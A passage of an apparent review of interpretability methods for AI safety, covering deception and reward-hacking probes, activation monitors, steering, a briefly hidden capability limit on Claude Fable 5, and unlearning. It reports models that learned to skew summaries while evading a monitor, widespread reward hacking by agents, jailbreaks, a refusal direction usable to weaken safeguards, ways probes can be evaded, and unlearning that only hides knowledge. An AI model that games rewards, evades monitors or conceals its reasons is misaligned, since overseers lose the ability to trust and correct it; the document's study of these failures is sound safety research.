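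Part of the difficulty is telling deliberate deception from a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but probably doesn't think about what they believe. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have picked up the habit without any plan. Whether a deception detector should go off depends on which explanation is true.

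The same doubt applies to the sleeper agents. If those models have only learned to respond to a trigger, a detector's success in ranking nearly all the bad cases above the good ones does not show that it can find a model with a plan.

Role-play causes a different problem. Chatbots usually answer honestly, so researchers often get examples of deception by putting the model in a story where its character has reason to lie. The model may then be following instructions about a character without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe. If the model contradicts something it said in another conversation, it could be lying, or the new context may have led it to a different answer that it "believes" just as much.

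Researchers can investigate single cases by changing the situation. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining after its owner has obviously stopped believing it, it has probably learned a habit rather than a way to influence the owner's beliefs. Similarly, researchers could change a language model's prompt so that a lie would no longer help, then see whether the model still tells it. This test is good but takes a lot of work for each example, and a detector needs many examples.

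Researchers have easier options. They could look for any statement that a model represents internally as false, whatever its motive, or take labels from the model's written reasoning. They could also train models to deceive, collect cases from real use, or train a detector on simple lies and hope it works on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues think all of these are worth trying but expect most to run into similar problems. For example, written reasoning works reasonably well as a source of labels for current models but may not for future ones.

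The argument is convincing against claims to have shown that a deception detector is reliable, but it is a weaker objection to using an unreliable one. A developer could use a weak detector to choose which transcripts people read first, where a false alarm would waste a few minutes. The argument also applies to methods other than probes, because someone who tries to catch a deceptive model by asking it follow-up questions needs labelled examples too.

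Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, falls between misuse and deception. A reviewer can often see from the transcript that a model copied an answer, but not whether the model internally represented this as cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three leading open models and three common tests of AI agents. These figures partly reflect a broad definition, which covers reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying solutions from memory.

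The researchers made probes by subtracting average activations on simple, invented code examples. To check what a probe had picked up, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast in speed tests but not in normal use, which is the same idea as in the code examples, though the subject is unrelated. The probes also caught cheating that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

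Goodfire suggests that developers could use the probes to pause training runs and repair tasks that encourage cheating. No developer appears to have said publicly that it does this, so these probes remain at level 1. As with any probes, someone who searches for inputs they miss may find some, and a model trained against them may learn to hide the signal.

### How much the monitors owe to interpretability

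Separate results count separately, so the discovery that a simple classifier can recover properties from activations is one finding, and the designs that made this work on live traffic are another. In the table, the delay for both ends in January 2026, when Google reported its deployment.

| Finding | Origin | Delay | Level | Would the tool exist without it? | Advantage over a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
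| Simple classifiers can recover properties from activations (Alain and Bengio) | Exploratory | About 9 years | 3 | Yes, at about the same time | Yes, on cost |
| Better ways to combine token scores and pass cases on | Goal-directed | About 1 year | 3 | Yes, but in a worse form | Yes, on cost and on long inputs |
| Probes on sparse autoencoder features for personal data | Goal-directed | Within one project | 3 | Yes, using a fine-tuned text model | Not shown |
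| Reward-hacking probes | Goal-directed | No known use yet | 1 | No tool yet | Caught cases that a text monitor missed |
| Deception probes | Goal-directed | No product yet | 1 | No tool yet | Hard to measure without good labels |

Alain and Bengio's work is exploratory by all three kinds of evidence. They said they wanted to understand layers, they chose experiments that compared layers, and they measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the categories at each one. They were also interested in diagnosing badly trained networks, but had no particular failure to fix. The later designs are goal-directed because their builders measured missed attacks, false alarms and compute use.

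The nine-year delay makes exploration look slower than it was, because for much of that time the problem had not yet appeared. In 2016 no chatbot could help with a cyberattack, so such a monitor would have had no use.

Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper was probably not essential to the development of the monitors. Hewitt and Liang list two other papers from that year that used linear classifiers in the same way on language, and Alain and Bengio cite related work from 2011. Without any of the literature on probing, the monitors would probably have come later, because engineers would have had less reason to expect a middle layer to contain usable information about a whole request.

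There is a good case for calling the result ordinary machine learning. Cascades became well known through a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. Google also ran an automated program search over about 2,500 probe designs, and it independently arrived at taking the highest token score. None of this required knowing what the weights meant. In the 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues, retraining the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier, which few people would call interpretability, worked better than any of the probes.

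Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the probes as building on the company's interpretability research, but doesn't name a finding that they depend on. The monitors, which are the field's best-documented products, count under the broad definition used here but not under the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic".

The advantage is clearest when cost matters. The 2025 study put the cost of its moving-average probe at about 0.1% of the cost of running the main model. The probe performed between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much as the main model. These cost figures are illustrative because the real ones are confidential. A developer with plenty of money could get better accuracy by running a large classifier on every request, but Google's and Anthropic's results suggest that adding a probe to the classifier can also improve accuracy.

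## From directions in activation space to steering

A probe measures where a model's activations lie along a direction, and steering pushes them along it. The best-documented uses of steering are in tests before a model's release. In June 2026, Anthropic also named steering as one way it might limit a public model, Claude Fable 5, without telling users, but it withdrew that safeguard within days.

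### How a steering vector works

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to flatter its users less, and has recorded its activations at one layer on some flattering answers and some plain ones. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(flattering) − mean(plain)

While the model writes a new answer, the developer adds a multiple of v to the activation h at every token:

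h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α should make the answers more flattering, and a negative one should make them plainer.

If each activation had only three numbers, two flattering answers might give (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), and two plain ones (1, 2, 0) and (3, 4, 0). The averages are (4, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 0), so v is (2, −2, 1). If the model's next activation is (3, 2, 2) and α is −0.5, the steered activation is (2, 3, 1.5), which is closer to the plain average.

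The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as the subject of the questions, but keeps every difference between them. If the flattering answers are also longer, the vector will partly represent length, and steering against flattery may make the answers shorter.

The other difficulty is choosing the strength. With α at −10, the steered activation in the example would be (−17, 22, −8), and the added part would be about seven times as long as the original. Most models rescale their activations before each layer, so the original numbers, which carry the user's question, would then have little effect. The model usually produces repetitive or meaningless text as a result. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that answers became less relevant to the instruction with every increase in strength, whichever steering method was used. In earlier layers, even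 the concept being added began to fade after a certain point. A developer therefore has to look for a strength that changes the trait without doing much damage to everything else.

### From word arithmetic to refusal

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues worked with small networks that gave each word a fixed list of numbers. They found that subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave a result close to the list for "queen". This suggested that a direction could represent a difference in meaning.

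Been Kim and colleagues used directions to explain image classifiers in 2018. They fitted a linear classifier to separate a network's activations on pictures of, say, stripes from its activations on random pictures, and called the direction that separated them a "concept activation vector". They then calculated how much a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". They did this to find out whether the network's answer was sensitive to stripes, not to change the answer.

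Several groups began steering language models in 2023. Alex Turner and colleagues had been studying how a small maze-solving network represents the cheese it was trained to reach, and found that subtracting a vector from its activations made it ignore the cheese. They then made vectors for a language model from single pairs of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used them to control the sentiment and topic of its writing, a method they called activation addition. Kenneth Li and colleagues started from a more practical problem, that a model may give a false answer even when its activations contain information about the true one. Their method, inference-time intervention, shifts activations in the parts of the model where they best separate true statements from false ones.

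Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others introduced representation engineering in the same year. To identify a direction for a trait such as honesty, they took the differences between many pairs of activations and found the direction along which those differences varied most. Hendrycks, a longtime critic of research on circuits, thus helped develop one of the main alternatives to it. Zou and others later built on the approach with circuit breakers, a way of training a model so that its harmful answers become incoherent.

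In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal depends largely on a single direction in each of 13 open chat models. This was useful to safety teams because it suggested that refusal training can have a shallow effect. The finding can also do harm, because people with an open model's weights can use it to weaken the model's refusals.

### Keeping unwanted traits out of fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. This can accidentally change the model's character. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Two projects in 2025 used directions in the activations to prevent such changes.

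Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others made "persona vectors" for traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up. Their method starts from a written description of the trait, uses a language model to write prompts that encourage or discourage it, and takes the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompts. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this work, the vectors can detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also used them to predict which training examples would cause such changes.

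To limit the damage, they steer the model towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. If the vector already supplies the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it, so much of the trait should disappear when the developer stops steering afterwards.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Helena Casademunt and colleagues, does the opposite. The researchers use sparse autoencoders or simpler statistics to search for directions that might represent unwanted concepts, then read the texts that activate each one most strongly to decide which to block. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each activation that lies along the blocked directions, so the model has to learn the task without them. They reported about a tenth as many misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the task.

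This was a goal-directed project that started from a known failure of fine-tuning and measured how much of it remained. The method is most attractive when a developer can't easily fix the training data, since otherwise the obvious thing to try is adding better examples. It also requires someone to recognise the unwanted concept among the candidates, which is easier for malice than for a subtle bias.

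### The Assistant Axis

According to Nanda's team, the project Christina Lu led began with the open question of what a chatbot's Assistant character is. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a hive, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations for each character and looked for the directions along which the characters differed most.

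The leading direction was similar in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were towards one end, and ghosts, bards and other fantastical characters were towards the other. The model's default character was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default character minus the average for the role-played ones, so it is another difference of two averages.

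They used the axis to follow simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed in character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

Models that had moved away from the Assistant were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). But the axis does not measure harm itself. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved a model about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

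To limit the drift, the researchers used a conditional form of steering that they call activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and h·v is the activation's position along it, the rule is:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the lowest position the rule allows. If τ is 3 and the activation is at 4, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If the activation is at 1, the rule adds 2v, which moves it to 3. Ordinary steering would push both activations by the same amount, including the one already in the normal range.

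Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 jailbreak prompts, designed to get around the models' rules by assigning them a harmful character. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation about consciousness with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and no longer encouraged the user's delusions.

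The 60% figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same jailbreaks and tests. These jailbreaks had worked 65–89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26–35% of them working. The researchers compared capped models with uncapped ones, not with models given a better system prompt or more safety training. None of the three was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, and Lu and colleagues say that making capping practical for real products is still an open problem.

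### Steering against simpler methods

AxBench tests how well different methods can bring a chosen concept into a model's answers. Wu and colleagues ran it on two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

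The researchers also tested most of the methods as detectors, by checking whether they could tell which texts contained the concept.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
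| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, used as a steering vector | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best steering method by a wide margin, and its lead was greater on the larger model. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference-of-averages method scored about 0.24 on both.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A detector can use any signal that correlates with a concept, but changing that signal may not affect whatever makes the model write about the concept. A direction's success in monitoring is therefore weak evidence that it will work for control. The detection test was also fairly easy, since counting words did almost as well as the best methods, possibly because language models wrote the test texts.

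Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels. They relabelled features using users' post tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each subject area they tested. Steering with these features worked about as well in several areas as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

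This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders contain some effective steering vectors. It is weaker evidence that the autoencoders are useful to a developer with a particular concept in mind, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had already found a good match. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

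*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests a reason for the gap. Common steering methods do not reproduce how a prompt affects the activations. Varying the steering strength from token to token brings them closer. Vectors applied this way compared well with prompting on AxBench and at giving a model a persona, but prompting remained stronger on a test with more complex instructions, which steering along one direction could not fully represent.

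Prompting is still the sensible choice for a developer who just wants a model to write about baseball. Safety teams sometimes have reasons to avoid a prompt. A user can try to talk the model out of following an instruction but can't do the same with a steering vector, and telling a model to treat a test as real might make it more suspicious. These are good reasons to try steering, but AxBench tested neither situation, so it doesn't show whether steering has an advantage there.

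### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said in its launch post that Fable would hand over three kinds of request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8: those involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever Fable handed over a request.

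The system card described a fourth safeguard, which the post left out. It covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. Fable would keep answering these requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user, through methods such as changing the prompt, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

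Researchers and policy experts were angry, including some who usually side with Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by the next day the company had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people probing it to find out what triggers it. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and cause fewer false alarms.

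The argument about probing is reasonable, because automated attacks often work by trying many prompts and keeping those that get through, and attackers learn much less from a slightly worse answer than from a refusal. But hiding the safeguard also prevents honest users from reporting false alarms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that safety researchers, whose work can look a lot like frontier development, became reluctant to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether the safeguard was weakening its answers.

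#### What Anthropic launched and withdrew

In the revised system card of June 11, Anthropic says that requests about frontier development in its apps now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Developers who use Fable through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. The card also says that the company launched and then replaced the first version, which "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

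Anthropic's documents therefore show that a hidden safeguard ran for a short time, but not that it used steering. A model can also be modified while it runs by switching on a small set of extra weights for flagged requests. Early prototypes, unlike the launched version, caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in the model. An overly strong steering vector could have caused those failures, but other methods might have too.

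#### Whether it was a safety use

Anthropic justified the restriction on safety grounds, saying it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. It also had a commercial reason, since its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the policy as a worry about rivals, especially in China. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over everyone else.

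A restriction on rivals would look much the same with either motive, so we can't tell from the safeguard which one mattered more. It is fair to call this a claimed safety use with a disputed purpose. It does not put steering at level 3, the level for tools running in a deployed product, because no deployment statement identifies steering as the method Anthropic used. If Anthropic later confirmed that it used steering, then steering would have reached level 3 for a few days.

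### How far steering has got

Steering reaches level 2 because Anthropic has used it to audit real models, starting with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment. Anthropic used it again in 2026 on Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. This time the researchers also steered with five control vectors made from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. One of their three test-related vectors clearly made the model talk less about being tested and misbehave more. The controls changed misbehaviour by a similar or smaller amount, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from reducing the model's awareness of testing.

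Anthropic also steered Mythos 5 away from the idea that someone would grade its code. The model then spent less time announcing that it had followed instructions and flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, and it scored lower in training exercises that reward such behaviour. The content of its solutions did not change much, which helped the auditors judge that the model's awareness of graders mostly affected its style.

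| Finding | Origin | Delay before use on a real model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction to the activations changes a language model's behaviour (2023) | Mixed | About 2 years | 2 |
| Refusal depends largely on one direction (2024) | Exploratory | No known use yet | 1 |
| Persona vectors (2025) | Goal-directed | No known use yet | 1 |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) | Goal-directed | No known use yet | 1 |
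| Assistant Axis and activation capping (2026) | Mixed | No known use yet | 1 |

The 2023 finding is mixed because Turner's group came to it from studying a maze-solving network, while Li's group wanted to reduce false answers. No single group was essential, since several arrived at similar methods within a year. The work on the Assistant Axis is also mixed because it began by mapping characters and shifted to reducing harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues' work is exploratory because they mainly wanted to know how models represent refusal, although the answer had obvious consequences for safety.

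Mikolov's word arithmetic is too early for a count that starts in 2015. If it were included, the one steering finding that a developer has used on a real model would have a clearly exploratory precursor. But the 2023 groups might well have developed their methods without it, because subtracting one average from another is among the first things a researcher would try with two sets of activations.

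## From locating knowledge to editing and unlearning

Steering changes a model's activations only while the steering is applied. Permanently removing knowledge from a model requires changing its weights, and knowing which weights hold that knowledge should help. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) seemed to have found those weights for simple facts. They looked for where a language model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and developed a way to rewrite that fact so that the model would put the tower in Paris.

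### Causal tracing

Their search method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching and needs three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the city wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

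The effect of that activation is how much of the right answer's probability it brings back:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

The researchers repeated this for 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points.

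Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Restoring the MLP's contribution at that last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject once the model has processed the whole name.

### Rewriting a fact

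To test this idea, they edited the weights of one MLP with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory. The matrix receives a key k, a list of numbers that stands for the subject, and returns a value v, which carries what the model knows about it. The researchers record the key k\* that the model produces for "Space Needle" and search for a value v\* that makes it answer "Paris". They then replace W with a new matrix Ŵ that turns k\* into v\*:

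Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the gap between the value the researchers want and the one the model now returns. C summarises the keys that come up in ordinary text, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia. It keeps the edit from disturbing those keys more than necessary.

In a small example that leaves out C, W initially returns every key unchanged. Editing W with the formula so that the key (1, 0) returns (3, 2) doesn't affect the output for (0, 1). But it changes the output for (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited key, from (1, 1) to (3, 3). Editing one fact can therefore disturb others with similar keys.

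A good edit should still hold when the prompt is reworded, and it should leave similar subjects unchanged. If an edit moves one Seattle landmark to another city, for example, the model should still place the others in Seattle. Meng and colleagues tested for both with thousands of false facts.

| Method, on GPT-2 XL | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
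|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. It also worked best in the middle layers and on the last token of the name, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects. The edits therefore seemed to confirm the theory of where the model stores facts.

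ROME changes one fact at a time and only in one direction. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, the model might still name it when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, and did not intend it for large-scale changes to models.

### Whether the location helped

Tracing and editing results matched on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also matched for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly, and found many outside the layers that people usually edit. They then used ROME to change each fact at nine different layers, a single layer at a time. If location matters, an edit should work better at layers where tracing finds more of that fact.

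Tracing results barely helped predict how well the edits worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, tracing alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace there (correlation −0.13).

This was not a demanding test, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, other measures of success and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closest to what a safety team would want. Across these variations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

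They attribute this to the way a model builds up its answer over many layers, which lets an edit at one layer override what others contribute. Tracing shows which layers carry a fact, but not where an edit will have the desired effect. AxBench showed a similar gap between detecting a concept and steering towards it.

More recent work suggests that facts may not have a location precise enough to be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reported that 15 of the 18 facts they tested required changing between 44 and 273 neurons.

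This weakens but doesn't refute a common argument for interpretability, that someone who understands how a model does something will know how to change it. Tracing helped Meng and colleagues choose which token to edit, and Hase and colleagues thought interpretability would probably improve editing at some point. They also tested only short English facts in fairly small models. But a researcher who claims that a finding will give developers control over a model should have to demonstrate that control separately.

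### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

A safety team usually wants to remove a whole subject from a model, such as how to build a biological weapon, and editing one fact at a time would be hopeless for that. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a way to measure progress on removing whole subjects. Dan Hendrycks, the critic of research on circuits, was one of its two senior authors. The benchmark, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the version in later use has about 3,670 questions.

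The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, because publishing the material itself would help attackers. To check that the public questions work as a stand-in, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

The first version of the paper also introduced an unlearning method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), which uses a steering vector as a training target. For a keyword such as "penetration testing", the researchers take the activations on "You are a novice at penetration testing" and subtract those on "You are an expert at penetration testing". The difference h should point towards knowing less about the subject. They then train the model on two kinds of text with two penalties:

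L_forget = ‖M_new(x_f) − (M_old(x_f) + c·h)‖²

L_retain = ‖M_new(x_r) − M_old(x_r)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

M_old and M_new are one layer's activations before and after training, x_f is text on the hazardous subject, and x_r is ordinary text from Wikipedia. The first penalty is small when hazardous text produces activations shifted a distance c towards "novice". The second is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before training, and α sets the weight of this second penalty.

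| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the models had lost nearly all their ability to answer this test's questions. Three earlier unlearning methods did worse on Zephyr-7B. The best of them on biology left the model at 45.2% and damaged its general knowledge more.

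CUT also removed too much, including knowledge that a student or a hospital might want. Scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. One neuron in Shone and Dunlap's study suggests why this is hard to avoid. It adds the word "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel, so a change that weakens the first answer could easily weaken the second.

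Later versions of the paper replaced CUT with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that other researchers usually compare theirs with. RMU pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random direction instead of a "novice" one, so it doesn't depend on anyone having found out how a model represents ignorance.

### Circuit breakers and sparse autoencoders

A few months later, Andy Zou and colleagues applied a similar idea to harmful behaviour in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their method trains a model to replace the internal states that would normally lead to a harmful answer with very different ones, so the answer breaks down. The name refers to electrical circuit breakers, not to circuits in the interpretability sense.

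*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that the original paper may have overestimated the defence's robustness to one kind of attack. That attack requires access to the model's internals, which users of a closed chatbot don't have, so the result matters most for open models.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested whether a developer could remove dangerous knowledge by finding the sparse autoencoder features for a subject and turning them down. They used two small Gemma models and the biology part of WMDP. Changing individual features could make a model fail some of the questions with little effect outside biology, but only when the features were set to negative values rather than zero. When they used many features to cover more topics, the side effects were similar to RMU's or worse.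 They concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve before the method could compete with fine-tuning.

Others have continued to work on unlearning with sparse autoencoders. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claims success in its title, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) shows that there was still interest last September. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) used features to edit the weights directly and reported that this removed concepts more precisely and reliably than other methods.

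### Whether the knowledge was gone

A low score could mean that a model still held the answer but didn't give it, so Li and colleagues trained linear probes to find the right answers in the unlearned models' activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack also failed to extract an answer from the unlearned Yi-34B, though they tried it on only one question per subject. They took these results as a sign that CUT does more than mask the knowledge, but acknowledged that it can't stop people from retraining an open model.

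The probe result is weaker evidence of unlearning than it looks. CUT changes the weights in only three layers and trains the model to produce altered activations on hazardous text. A probe that finds nothing in those activations shows that the answer is missing from them, but the weights that used to produce it may be largely intact.

Later tests that did not look inside the model gave more reason to doubt unlearning. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that most of the supposedly removed knowledge could return after further training that did not include the facts they tested. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that another team also recovered supposedly removed facts.

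In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic Fellows programme study of how unlearning methods work. They took public models that other researchers had trained to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They interpreted each neuron by both the texts that activate it and what it adds to the model's output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at the texts.

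Models normally answer WMDP questions by choosing A, B, C or D, but Shone and Dunlap also scored them without the letters, by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of each answer. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Some models with letter scores close to chance still had much of the knowledge.

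Examining the neurons helped explain this. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger that disrupts the model's calculations. The methods that looked best on the ordinary test produced models of this kind. Other models seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output. The researchers could also bring back some of the suppressed answers, which makes it less likely that the models had ranked them first by chance. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

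Hiding knowledge may be almost as safe as deleting it if a company keeps its model's weights private and users can't undo the suppression. The difference is crucial for an open model, because anyone can change the weights.

Shone and Dunlap also tested their neurons on other safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

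### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead filter the dangerous material out of the training data with keyword lists and ordinary text classifiers, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. In 2024, Li and colleagues objected that most people who use a model have no say in its training data, and that fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

The second objection has proved a bigger problem for unlearning than for filtering. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch on data without the most dangerous biology. These models withstood far more retraining on the missing subject than models given safety treatments after training, including circuit breakers, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Casper had been asking interpretability researchers since 2023 to test their methods against this kind of baseline.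 A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, so it needs other safeguards.

OpenAI said it filtered some hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. Unlearning still has one clear advantage over filtering, because a developer can apply it to a finished model when a danger is discovered late or retraining would cost too much.

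### Classing the findings

Meng and colleagues' work is exploratory, because they set out to learn how models store facts and chose experiments that tested a theory about it. They compared ROME with rival editing methods mainly to support the theory. Their funding included an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy and money from DARPA's explainable AI programme, but that doesn't change how the work is classified. CUT, circuit breakers and unlearning with sparse autoencoders are goal-directed, because each began with a practical problem and measured progress on it. The neuron study is mixed, since Part 1 answers theoretical objections to studying neurons and Part 2 looks for uses.

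| Finding | Origin | Level | Advantage over a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing shows where a model recalls a fact (2022) | Exploratory | 1 | None for choosing the layer to edit |
| Changing activations on hazardous text lowers test scores (CUT and RMU, 2024) | Goal-directed | At least 1 | Beat earlier unlearning methods, but filtering resists retraining better |
| Circuit breakers (2024) | Goal-directed | At least 1 | Disputed, and filtering resists retraining better |
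| Unlearning with sparse autoencoder features (2024) | Goal-directed | 1 | Similar or larger side effects than RMU |
| Neurons show how unlearned models hide knowledge (2026) | Mixed | 1 | Explains failures that other tests can detect |

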